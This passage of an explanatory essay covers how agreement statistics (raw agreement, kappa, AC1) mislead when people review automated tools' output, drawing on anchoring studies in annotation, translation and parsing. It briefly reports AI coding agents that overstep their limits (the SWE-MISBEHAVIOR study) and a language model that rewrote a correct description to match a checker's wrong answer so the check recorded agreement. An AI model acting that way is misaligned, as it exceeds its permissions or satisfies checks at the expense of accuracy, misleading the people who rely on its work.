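Each remaining error may also do more damage. If a team drops later tests because the tool has a good record, nothing else will stop an error that the reviewer misses. With the better tool, *L* would have to be about three times as high to make looking as worthwhile as before, or about six times as high if the remaining errors are harder to see.

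The formula's 3.3% is an average, so a reviewer who can tell which unflagged items are riskier should check those first. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that the person who does the checking may not be the one harmed by a missed error. A radiologist spends the two minutes but the patient is harmed by a missed cancer, so the amount of checking that suits the reviewer may be too little for everyone else.

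People don't seem to follow the formula closely either. It gives equal weight to how likely an error is and how serious it would be, but in the experiments reported in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, when a target's rarity conflicted with the reward for finding it, rarity had the stronger effect. People also rely on poor tools to save mental effort, even though *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that an aid with a reliability below about 70 to 75% can leave them worse off than no aid.

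Even a reviewer who wanted to follow it would struggle to estimate *p*. Someone who skims the 900 items and catches only three of the 30 errors will see an error rate of one in 300 and may conclude that checking is a waste of time. Careful spot checks can also mislead. A reviewer who opens 45 unflagged items and has a two-in-three chance of catching each error has a 36% chance of finding none, or 71% with the better tool.

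Feedback could correct these estimates, but only if it includes the misses. Caruso and colleagues found that when people learned after every item whether they had been right, they became even more reluctant to report rare targets. This was probably because nearly every message confirmed that they had been right to report nothing. Reviewers at work usually hear even less about their misses. A radiologist who calls back a healthy woman can learn of the mistake from her next tests, but a missed cancer may not come to light for years, and then perhaps at another hospital. In a mammogram experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, participants became too ready to report cancer after researchers exaggerated their misses in the feedback.

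## What does an agreement figure measure?

Teams can easily count how often a reviewer and a tool give the same verdict, but they rarely find out how many errors their reviewers missed. The agreement count is not a reliable measure of quality, because it also depends on how often each one flags anything, and both can be wrong about an item they agree on.

### Raw agreement and chance

In the batch of 1,000 items, the tool flags 70 of the 100 errors, along with 30 sound items. Suppose a reviewer checks every item without seeing the flags. The reviewer finds 80 errors, including 56 of the 70 the tool flagged, and wrongly marks 30 sound items, one of which the tool also flagged.

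| | Reviewer marks | Reviewer passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool flags | 57 | 43 | 100 |
| Tool does not flag | 53 | 847 | 900 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers, human or automated, give the same verdict. Here they agree on 57 + 847 = 904 items, or 90.4%. A person who marked nothing would agree with the tool on 900 items, so 90.4% is less impressive than it sounds.

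The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance. Imagine that the tool flagged 10% of items at random and the reviewer marked 11% at random. Both would mark 0.10 × 0.11 = 1.1% of the items and both would pass 0.90 × 0.89 = 80.1%, so they would agree on 81.2% without judging anything. Kappa is the agreement above that level as a share of the most there could be:

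kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For this reviewer, kappa is (0.904 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812), or about 0.49. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Many researchers describe their results with Landis and Koch's labels, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes.

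An improvement in percentage agreement can look different when measured by kappa. *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether a written description of an old program matches its code. A language model answers questions about the program from the description alone, and a separate step compares each answer with one taken from the code. The verdict is "agree", "contradict" or "gap", where a gap means that the description doesn't cover the point. An expert checked the verdicts on 120 questions and upheld 93 (78%) for the original descriptions and 109 (91%) for the revised ones.

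Kappa rose only from 0.63 to 0.65. The revised descriptions contained fewer faults, so the tool marked 100 of the 120 questions "agree" and the expert marked 105. That raised chance agreement from about 0.4 to 0.74. With raw agreement at 0.91, kappa is (0.91 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.65. Much of the rise in raw agreement came from the drop in the number of faults to disagree about.

### When errors are rare

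Kappa can be close to zero even when two reviewers agree on nearly everything. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of AI coding agents that overstep their limits, compared a language model's verdicts with those of human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for one kind of violation but slightly negative for two rare kinds, even though raw agreement was high.

Suppose two reviewers each mark five items out of 1,000, with none in common. They agree on 990 items, or 99%. Two people marking at random at that rate would agree on 99.005%, so kappa is just below zero. If the reviewers had marked one item in common, kappa would rise to 0.20.

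Statisticians call this the prevalence problem or the kappa paradox. It is less paradoxical than it sounds, because these two reviewers agree that nearly everything is fine but disagree completely about what is wrong. The jump from zero to 0.20 matters more in practice, because one item can change the impression a study gives.

Kappa also depends on how researchers choose their sample. Erata and colleagues had a reviewer judge whether pairs of questions meant the same thing. A model had already compared the pairs, but the reviewer did not see its verdicts. The reviewer and the model agreed on 51 of 53 pairs, for a kappa of 0.73. But the sample contained all three pairs that the model had called different and only 50 of the 280 it had called the same. If the reviewer had judged all 283 pairs and disagreed with the model at the same rate, raw agreement would still have been 96%, but kappa would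 have dropped to about 0.34.

Because of these problems, many authors now report a measure called AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet introduced. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. If *m* is the average share of items that the two reviewers mark, AC1 puts chance agreement at

2 × *m* × (1 − *m*)

AC1's chance term is never more than 0.5, and it shrinks as marks become rarer, while kappa's grows towards 1. Gwet reasons that reviewers guess on only some items, and that a very lopsided set of verdicts suggests little guessing. For the reviewer in the example, *m* is 0.105, so chance agreement is 0.19 under AC1 and 0.81 under kappa. AC1 is therefore 0.88, while kappa is 0.49.

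*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 had the advantage of varying less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. It also cites Vach and Gerke's objection that AC1 rests on a different model of agreement and so is not a repaired kappa. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, the labels used for kappa values, such as "substantial", don't apply to AC1 either, but researchers still use them. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models that interpret video, reports an AC1 of 0.879 between two quality checkers and describes agreement across its subject areas as "substantial to near-perfect".

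More seriously, AC1 can be high for someone who does no work. The person who marks nothing in the batch of 1,000 has an AC1 of 0.89 with the tool, slightly higher than the 0.88 of the reviewer who found 80 errors. Kappa for the person who marks nothing is zero.

In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which studies complaints about AI on social media, kappa fell to 0.000 on some sets of items because one annotator had given every item the same verdict. The researchers attribute this to the prevalence problem and point to the high AC1 and raw agreement instead. The annotator may have been right every time, but identical verdicts provide no evidence that the annotator can tell good items from bad ones, so a kappa of zero seems fair.

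Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used AC1 for the same reason. They asked an AI reviewer and human experts whether each of 40 statistical analyses by AI agents contained a serious error. Three experts judged each analysis, and the majority passed 31 of the 40. The AI matched the majority on 28 (70%), with an AC1 of 0.52, which Miao and colleagues call moderate agreement. The experts agreed less with each other, with an average AC1 of 0.30.

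A reviewer who passed all 40 analyses unread would have matched the experts' majority on 31, three more than the AI did, with an AC1 of 0.72. The published figures imply that the AI passed 29 analyses and found fault with only four of the nine that the experts rejected. Kappa between the AI and the experts' majority is 0.20, which Landis and Koch would label "slight". With 40 analyses, none of these numbers is precise, but 70% agreement is weak support for the AI as a detector of bad analyses.

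Reporting agreement separately for flagged and unflagged items avoids much of the argument about chance. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends giving one figure for positive results and one for negative results. In the batch, the reviewer marked 57 of the tool's 100 flagged items (57%) and passed 847 of the 900 unflagged ones (94%). A reviewer who marked nothing would score 0% and 100%. Reversing the comparison gives a different figure, since the tool flagged only 52% of the items that the reviewer marked. The FDA discourages relying on raw agreement or kappa alone, because either can look good when agreement on positive or negative results is very low.

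### From agreement to accuracy

None of these measures depends on which items contain errors. But the connection between agreement and accuracy is simple for yes/no verdicts, because when two reviewers disagree, exactly one is right.

Let *A* be raw agreement and *w* the share of items on which both reviewers are wrong. Both are right on *A* − *w* of the items, and exactly one is right on 1 − *A*. Adding the two reviewers' accuracies counts each item that both got right twice, and each item that only one got right once:

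sum of accuracies = 2 × (*A* − *w*) + (1 − *A*) = 1 + *A* − 2*w*

Dividing by two gives

average accuracy = (1 + *A*) / 2 − *w*

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derive the same relationship in terms of error rates. The relationship is exact and holds whether or not the reviewers influence each other.

In the example, the tool is right on 940 items and the reviewer on 950, for an average accuracy of 94.5%. Both are wrong on seven items because they missed the same six errors and marked the same sound item. The formula gives (1 + 0.904) / 2 − 0.007, which is also 94.5%.

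Anyone with the two sets of verdicts can count *A* but not *w*, because the verdicts match whether both reviewers are right or both are wrong. If two reviewers agree on 99.4% of items, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3%, if every shared verdict is wrong, to 99.7%, if every shared verdict is right. The low end is implausible, but when only one item in ten contains an error, a *w* of a few percentage points is enough to represent a large share of the errors.

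One way to fill the gap is to assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. Then *w* is the product of their error rates, which is the assumption Wu, Lawhern and colleagues (2018), in *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation*, made to get a first estimate of the accuracy of 13 automatic classifiers. With only two reviewers, there is still one equation and two unknown error rates, so someone must also assume, for instance, that both have the same error rate *e*:

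*A* = 1 − 2*e* + 2*e*²

If the tool and the reviewer make errors independently, agreement of 90.4% implies an error rate of 5.1%, or an accuracy of 94.9%. This is slightly above the true average of 94.5% because real errors are harder to judge than sound items, so the tool and the reviewer fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent. Platanios and colleagues point out that without an assumption such as independence, the equations have infinitely many solutions.

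Agreement can even rise because a correct item becomes wrong. Erata and colleagues give an example from a trial in which a language model revised descriptions to remove mismatches their tool had found. One description correctly said that leaving a certain menu takes the user to the sign-on screen. The tool had extracted the wrong answer from the code, so it reported a contradiction. The model then changed the description to match the wrong answer, and the next check recorded agreement. In the formula, *A* and *w* both rise by one item's share, and average accuracy falls by half that.

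### Two reviewers of the same batch

Suppose a second person reviews the same 1,000 items with the flags visible and relies heavily on them. This reviewer accepts all 70 correct flags and 27 of the 30 false ones, and finds only three of the errors that the tool missed.

| | Independent reviewer | Reliant reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement with the tool | 90.4% | 99.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.97 |
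| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Share of the tool's flags the reviewer also marks | 57% | 97% |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 20 | 27 |
| Errors missed by both reviewer and tool | 6 | 27 |
| Items on which both are wrong | 7 | 54 |

The reliant reviewer has far higher agreement on every measure but is slightly less accurate and misses seven more errors. Their accuracies are close because most items are sound and both reviewers pass nearly all of them. The gap in errors found is much larger when a team combines each reviewer's marks with the tool's. The independent reviewer and the tool together find 94 of the 100 errors, while the reliant reviewer and the tool find 73.

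For the reliant reviewer, assuming independent errors gives an estimated error rate that is far too low. The same equation converts 99.4% agreement into an error rate of 0.3%, but the true average for reviewer and tool is 5.7%. The difference comes from the 54 errors they shared. In half of these, both missed a real error, and in the other half, the tool flagged a sound item and the reviewer accepted the flag.

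Correcting for chance doesn't help, because the chance term depends only on how often each side marks items. The agreement expected if both sides marked at their usual rates without looking at the items or each other's marks is 0.81 for the independent reviewer and 0.82 for the reliant one. If one side copies the other's marks, the extra agreement raises kappa as much as if both had recognised the same errors. A reviewer who copied every flag without opening any items would score a perfect 1 on kappa, AC1 and agreement on positive cases.

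The same kappa can mean different things depending on how people did the review. The expert whose verdicts gave Erata and colleagues a kappa of 0.65 had seen the tool's verdicts and AI-drafted judgments. For the revised descriptions, the expert changed only seven of the 120 drafts. The drafts may have been good, but we can't tell from the kappa how many of the other 113 judgments the expert would have reached alone. Experiments have found that visible suggestions raise agreement.

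The FDA's guidance warns of a closely related problem in medical testing. If a new test's result helps determine the verdict it is later compared with, the comparison will tend to overstate agreement. Hiding the tool's output from reviewers removes this source of agreement, but people and tools can still make the same mistakes, as when the independent reviewer and the tool both missed the same six errors.

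### What agreement does establish

Agreement measures consistency, and a low figure can be more informative than a high one. Five specialists reviewed 24 faults that Erata and colleagues' tool had reported in a later trial and decided whether each was genuine. On the 18 faults where everyone reached a decision, pairs of specialists agreed 61% of the time, and a version of kappa for more than two people was only 0.13.

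Most of the disagreement was about screens and navigation. On ten faults of this kind, the votes split 24 to 24, with two undecided, while on seven faults concerning data and business rules, 34 of the 35 votes were "genuine". The specialists disagreed about which parts of the old interface the new system needed to keep, so the remedy would be clearer instructions rather than more careful reviewers. If they had copied one another's votes, nobody would have noticed that the instructions were ambiguous.

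Disagreement also sets a minimum number of mistakes, because when two reviewers give different yes/no verdicts, one of them must be wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate. The independent reviewer and the tool disagree on 96 items, so they must average at least 48 errors. Their actual average is 55. For the reliant reviewer and the tool, the minimum is only three, but the actual average is 57.

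High agreement does limit how far apart two accuracies can be. Where both reviewers are right or both are wrong, neither gains on the other, so their accuracies can differ by no more than the share of items on which they disagree:

difference in accuracy ≤ 1 − *A*

If a team has measured the tool's accuracy on this batch as 94.0% and finds 99.4% agreement, the reviewer's accuracy must be between 93.4% and 94.6%. The reliant reviewer is at the top of that range because they were right in all six disagreements. The team can infer one accuracy from the other only if it has a reference standard for the first. If agreement is close and the tool does badly, the reviewer does badly too.

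The limit is much less useful for recall when errors are rare. Suppose two readers examine 1,000 mammograms, five of which show cancer, and agree on 99.4% of them. They disagree on six exams, so one reader could have found all five cancers and the other none.

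## How does showing the tool's answer first change agreement?

Teams often judge an automated tool by comparing its output with labels that people have checked. If the checkers could see the tool's output, they may have left some of its mistakes in the labels, and the comparison then counts those mistakes as correct. Several experiments have measured this effect by having people do the same work with and without seeing the tool's output.

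### Labels suggested by GPT-4

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 350 online workers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. In the main set of 200 excerpts, New Yorkers talked about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing from 20 labels such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a plain list, as a list with a note that they came from AI, or as highlighted answers on the form.

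To score GPT-4, the researchers treated a label as correct if at least three of the five people had applied it. They then calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4's labels matched people's labels more closely when those people had seen its suggestions. Its F1 score averaged 0.47 across the 20 labels when compared with the labels of people who had worked unaided, and 0.79 when compared with those of people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. F1 is 1 when precision and recall are both perfect, and it is low if either of them is low. GPT-4's output was the same in both comparisons, and only the people's labels differed. With suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

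Annotators' labels also converged on the suggestions. All five annotators applied the same 8% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they worked unaided, and 28% to 38% when they could see the suggestions, with the highest share when the form already had the labels highlighted. A majority applied 40% of GPT-4's labels unaided and at least 81% in every version with suggestions, including the one that told annotators the suggestions came from an AI.

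Having five annotators doesn't solve the problem if all five see the same suggestions. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but it can amplify a bias that all the annotators share. Suppose each person applies a given label 45% of the time unaided and 70% of the time after seeing it suggested, an increase of 25 points. If they decide independently, a majority of the five will apply the label 41% of the time unaided and 84% of the time with the suggestion, an increase of 43 points.

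The annotators do not seem to have been careless. Those who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those who didn't, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. They failed questions that tested their understanding of the task about as often as the unaided group. They also felt more confident, so a team checking their speed and self-reported confidence would not have noticed that their labels had shifted.

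Schroeder and colleagues describe the higher scores as inflated, but some of the rise may be real. People choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of it. Unaided annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while those who saw a plain list of suggestions applied it to 19. Perhaps the first group missed most of the examples, or perhaps GPT-4 used the label too freely and the second group accepted its suggestions. The task is subjective, and the experiment had no expert labels to show which explanation is right. An analyst using the unaided labels would conclude that New Yorkers rarely based their vaccine decisions on data, while one using the labels from the second group would conclude that this motive was as common as wanting to get back to normal.

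Unaided labels can also give a misleading score. In the batch of 1,000 items, the tool's true F1 score is 0.70, but a team that used either reviewer's verdicts as the reference standard would get a different figure.

| Verdicts used as the reference standard | Tool's precision | Tool's recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct verdicts | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |
| Independent reviewer | 57% | 52% | 0.54 |
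| Reliant reviewer | 97% | 97% | 0.97 |

Comparing the tool with an independent reviewer understates the tool's performance, because the tool loses marks whenever the reviewer makes a mistake that the tool avoided. GPT-4's real score could therefore be between 0.47 and 0.79.

### Correcting a parser's output

Trained annotators who follow detailed rules are also drawn towards a tool's answers. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied people correcting the output of parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. For each word, a parser picks a head (the word it depends on) and names the relation between them, such as subject or object. The word counts as correct only if both are right.

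Five MIT students with months of training and practice worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student marked the structure from scratch and a second corrected that student's work. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected that of another parser, RBG. The students did not know whether a person or a program had produced the version they were correcting. The researchers then scored both parsers against each of the three resulting reference standards.

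| Reference standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-made annotation, corrected | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The Turbo parser's apparent error rate was 17.7% against the human-made version but 10.8% against its own output after students had corrected it. Turbo also scored two points higher against the corrected output of another parser, RBG, than against the human-made version. The two parsers make some of the same choices, and the students had left many of these in place.

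The parsers score almost the same against the human-made reference standard. A team that built its standard by correcting Turbo's output would conclude that Turbo was 4 points better, while a team that corrected RBG's output would find RBG ahead by 3.5 points. This kind of bias can therefore change which tool a team buys, as well as how good it thinks the tool is.

The researchers had the fifth student choose the better version wherever the two differed, without knowing where each came from. These judgments favored the human-made version in 57% to 64% of cases. The students correcting the parsers' output had evidently left in some choices that another trained person considered worse.

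However, the judges preferred the parser-based version in more than a third of cases, so the parsers probably deserved part of their higher scores. Also, two students had worked on the human-made version and only one on each parser's output, so some of the human-made version's advantage may have come from the second student's work rather than from avoiding anchoring.

Most of the damage occurred where the parsers disagreed. When a student kept a choice that only one parser had made, and the human-made version was different, the judges preferred the human-made version 74% to 85% of the time. That figure was only 52% to 58% when both parsers had made the same choice. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the words on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch.

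### Correcting a more accurate parser

Many language projects start from a tool's output because early evidence favoured this approach. In a 1993 experiment for the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically annotated English, annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech tags when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's tags. The researchers concluded that correcting was faster and gave more accurate and more consistent results.

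Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2022), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, reached a similar conclusion with Czech newspaper text, but found no clear gain in accuracy. Four annotators worked on eight texts of about 1,250 words each. On each text, two of them corrected a parser's output and the other two started from scratch. Every annotator did both kinds of work.

When the annotators had no other help, those correcting the parser's output got 95.0% of words right and those starting from scratch got 94.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. Starting from scratch took 1.7 times as long.

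The reference standard in this experiment was fairly well protected against the parser's influence. The people who had written the annotation rules compared all four versions of each text and settled the differences. If both correctors left the same parser mistake uncorrected, the comparison would still reveal it unless the two people working from scratch had made it too. But Mikulová and colleagues scored the parser only against this combined standard, so their results don't show how much higher it would have scored against its own corrected output.

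Agreement between annotators improved much more than accuracy. Cohen's kappa for the relation labels was 0.96 when people worked from scratch and 0.99 when they corrected the parser. When two annotators had chosen the same head for a word, they disagreed on its label about 4% of the time from scratch and 1% of the time when correcting. Label errors fell far less, from about 2.1% to 1.6% of the words with the right head. These figures are rough because they were calculated from rounded results, but they suggest that much of the extra agreement came from pairs of annotators leaving the same parser mistakes in place. A project that judged its labels by kappa would have overestimated how much their accuracy had improved.

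In the translation experiment with AI error marks, agreement was closer and the labels also matched an expert evaluation more closely, so closer agreement does not show that the suggestions made the labels worse either.

### Does the tool's accuracy explain the difference?

The Czech parser scored about 91% on similar text, although changes to the annotation rules lowered its score somewhat in the experiment. The two English parsers scored about 82% against the human-made version. A more accurate tool gives people fewer mistakes to overlook, so this difference in accuracy could explain why suggestions lowered quality in one experiment and not in the other.

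Let *t* be the share of items the tool gets wrong and *k* the share of those errors that the reviewer leaves in place. If the reviewer fixes the rest and spoils none of the tool's correct answers, the error rate of the finished labels is

*t* × *k*

Suppose a reviewer leaves half of a parser's errors uncorrected. Then 9% of the finished labels will be wrong if the parser is 82% accurate, and 4.5% if it is 91% accurate. The Czech annotators got 5.5% of words wrong when they worked from scratch. Compared with that rate, the reviewer would do worse with the weaker parser than without it, and slightly better with the stronger one.

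Accuracy does not remove the bias in the tool's own score, though. A team that scores the tool against the reviewed labels will count only the errors that the reviewer changed, so the tool's apparent error rate is

*t* × (1 − *k*)

If the reviewer leaves half of each parser's errors uncorrected, each parser's apparent error rate is half its true one. The weaker parser would seem to be 91% accurate instead of 82%, and the stronger one 95.5% instead of 91%. Better tools gain fewer percentage points, but the reviewed labels understate their error rates in the same proportion.

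Other results from Berzak and colleagues' experiment fit this. The students also corrected part-of-speech tags, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on. The tagger used with Turbo was 95.3% accurate against the human-made version and 97.6% accurate against the students' corrections of its own output. Its apparent errors fell by half, a larger proportional drop than the parser's 39%, even though the tagger was already much more accurate. Some of its apparent errors may have been mistakes in the human-made version, so part of this drop could be genuine.

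The tagging results also give reason to doubt that accuracy fully explains the loss of quality. Both tagging programs were more accurate than the Czech parser, but where the tags differed, the judges preferred the human-made ones 64% of the time for one program and 57% for the other, although the second result was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment on Chinese, which Mikulová and colleagues review, tested the idea more directly by giving people the output of a stronger and a weaker parser. Both parsers saved time without lowering accuracy.

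The studies differ in other ways that could matter. The English sentences came from learners and contained grammatical mistakes, while the Czech text came from a newspaper. People labelling reasons for getting vaccinated also have less clear criteria for rejecting a suggestion than people applying detailed grammatical rules. Tool accuracy probably explains part of the difference in quality, but a team can't assume that an accurate tool won't affect its reviewers' judgements.

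### Testing highlights on people who never saw them

A team can check whether visible flags have influenced its figures by having some people do the same work without them. In their study of translators, Sarti and colleagues compared the highlights with the edits of the group that had worked without them, and recalculated precision and recall. The highlights could not have influenced those edits.

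For the highlights from the trained model, the results were as follows.

| | Italian, highlights visible | Italian, highlights never seen | Dutch, highlights visible | Dutch, highlights never seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of highlighted text that translators edited (precision) | 28% | 14% | 24% | 28% |
| Share of edited text that was highlighted (recall) | 22% | 35% | 33% | 24% |
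| How many times as likely highlighted text was to be edited as other text | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Some groups edited much more than others, which affects precision, so the last row accounts for this. Someone who rewrites every sentence will edit all the highlighted text, even if the highlights are badly chosen.

For Dutch, visible highlights made the tool look better. When translators could see them, highlighted text was 3.4 times as likely to be edited as other text. Without the highlights' influence, that figure was closer to 2.3, and recall fell from 33% to 24%. Both measures also fell for the other two kinds of highlight.

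In the Dutch figures, translators edited about 12% of the text the tool didn't highlight when they worked without highlights, and 7% when they worked with them. The drop for highlighted text was proportionally much smaller, from 28% to 24%. This pattern is consistent with people relying on flags and leaving more of the text alone because nothing marks it as suspect, but the text they left alone may still have been fine.

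In the Italian results, precision halved from 28% to 14% when the researchers used edits by people who had not seen the highlights. This suggests that visible highlights had prompted unnecessary edits. But the other two measures improved with the same change.

Italian translators who could see the model's highlights changed 16% of the text, compared with 5% for those who couldn't. Many of their extra edits were outside the highlights, where they changed about 14% of the text instead of 4%. Showing the highlights made the tool look more precise, but the extra edits outside them made it look worse at picking out the text that most needed attention.

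Each group had only three translators per language, so personal editing habits may account for some of these differences. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may also play a part. Even so, translators who never saw the model's highlights edited the highlighted text more often than expected by chance. Highlighted text was 3.5 times as likely as other text to contain edits for Italian and 2.3 times as likely for Dutch, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 times for randomly placed highlights.

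Highlights could also be useful in practice. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers, and translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them than those without. However, the tools had highlighted most of these errors, so the result provides little evidence about how well translators catch serious errors that are not highlighted.

### Visible labels in current research

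Researchers who build search engines increasingly use language models to judge whether search results are relevant, sometimes with people checking the models' labels. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, warn of a "rubber-stamp effect", where people approve the labels without examining them carefully. They argue that people tend to conform to an answer they have already seen, and that tiredness and repetition gradually turn checking into passive agreement. The evaluation then reflects the model's judgement, even though a person approved every label.

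The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* explains that teams can make the problem worse by using the reviewed labels to improve the model. If a team gives the model these labels as examples to follow, any mistakes the reviewers missed become part of its instructions. The article also notes drawbacks to working without suggestions. People grading long answers alone may interpret the criteria differently or overlook relevant information, and the work is slow and tedious.

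To measure the effect, Dietz and colleagues propose comparing fully manual labels with labels people produced by checking a model's output, which is essentially what Schroeder and Berzak did. They also suggest inserting wrong labels on purpose to see whether reviewers catch them. This takes less work, but randomly changed labels, like the planted nonsense in the translation experiment, are probably easier to spot than a good model's own mistakes. The test can therefore identify reviewers who clearly aren't checking properly, but a reviewer who passes may still be accepting plausible mistakes.

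Recent studies still rely on reviewers who can see the labels. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, audited automatic detectors that label the behaviour of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks step by step using tools. The agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes gave wrong results. The detectors examined the record of each attempt and labelled whether the agent checked a result, whether it recovered from a wrong one, and whether its final answer was correct.

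One of the researchers reviewed 90 records with the labels in view. For 67 of them, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately, which, as acknowledged in the paper, "favors agreement". Two other annotators then reviewed 40 randomly chosen records without seeing any labels. Not every question applied to every record, so the totals vary.

| Question | Agreement with labels visible | First blind annotator | Second blind annotator |
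| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was the final answer correct? | 67 of 67 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Did the agent recover from a wrong result? | 19 of 19 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| Did the agent check a result? | 67 of 81 | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

The perfect agreement on final answers came entirely from the one-step confirmations, so it was weak evidence on its own. The blind annotators' results make it much more convincing. Comparing an answer with the known solution is simple, so the visible labels probably did little harm there.

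Agreement about recovery was slightly lower in the blind review, but hiding the labels may not be the reason. The first reviewer had chosen the 90 records by hand, and the researchers had used some of them to improve the recovery detector before measuring its agreement.

The first reviewer could see the detector's labels for checking but still agreed with them only weakly, with a kappa of 0.29. Kappa for the two blind annotators was 0.28 and −0.18. The first reviewer rejected the label 14 times, mostly because the detector treated any repeated calculation as a check, even when an agent was stuck in a loop. The blind annotators also disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.29, so part of the problem is deciding what counts as checking.

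*HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its human review more narrowly. The paper tests how well language models reason about rules and policies, such as deciding which of two conflicting rules applies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra classified the errors in 320 answers. A person then reviewed 64 of these classifications with GPT-6 Astra's verdicts in view, and agreed fully with 46, agreed partly with 18, and rejected none outright.

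The researchers state that this measures agreement with annotations the reviewer could see, not the annotations' accuracy or agreement between independent annotators. They also report that the reviewer and GPT-6 Astra disagreed on whether there was a definite error in seven of the 64 answers. A reader who saw only that the reviewer had rejected none of the classifications would miss these disagreements. The published error counts still use GPT-6 Astra's original classifications, not the reviewer's corrections.

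## Can agreement mislead when the human works blind?

Hiding the tool's output prevents it from influencing a reviewer, but the reviewer and the tool can still miss the same errors. Dense tissue can hide a cancer from both a radiologist and software, and an ambiguous sentence can cause both a translator and a language model to make mistakes. When people and tools fail on the same items, they agree more often without being any more accurate.

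### Independence given the truth

Two accurate reviewers will agree on most items even if they never communicate, because both respond to what is really there. The useful question is whether their mistakes coincide more often than chance would produce. Two reviewers are independent given the truth if, among the items that contain an error, one reviewer's miss does not change the chance that the other misses it too, and if the same holds for false alarms among the sound items. For missed errors, this means

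share both miss = share the tool misses × share the reviewer misses

In the batch of 1,000 items, the tool misses 30% of the 100 errors and the blind reviewer misses 20%. If their judgments are independent given each item's true status, both miss 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of the errors, or six, as in the earlier examples. But the number missed by both could be larger or smaller, even if the reviewer still finds 80 errors and wrongly marks 30 sound items.

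| | No misses coincide | Independent | Shared difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors both miss | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Errors at least one finds | 100 | 94 | 85 |
| Raw agreement | 89.2% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Reviewer's accuracy | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

When the human and the automated flag miss the same 15 errors, agreement rises from 90.4% to 92.2%, and more than twice as many errors go undetected by both. Of the three pairs, the one that catches every error has the lowest agreement.

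The tool and the reviewer can both miss the same 15 errors without any contact between them. Suppose 20 of the 100 errors are hard, and the tool misses 18 of them and the reviewer 16. Of the 80 easy errors, the tool misses 12 and the reviewer four. Even if their misses are independent within each group, they will both miss about 18 × 16 / 20 = 14.4 hard errors and 12 × 4 / 80 = 0.6 easy ones, for a total of 15.

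More generally, let *t* and *r* be the chances that the tool and the reviewer miss a particular error. Then

share both miss = average *t* × average *r* + covariance of *t* and *r*

The covariance is positive if the same errors tend to be hard for both, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Here it is 0.09, which raises the share from 6% to 15%.

### Programs written separately

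Software engineers ran into this problem while trying to make critical systems, such as aircraft controls, more reliable. They had several teams write the same program separately, ran all the versions at once and used the majority's output. Some also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating matching outputs as correct, which would save the work of working out the right answer. Both methods assume that separate teams make different mistakes.

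Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students used the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

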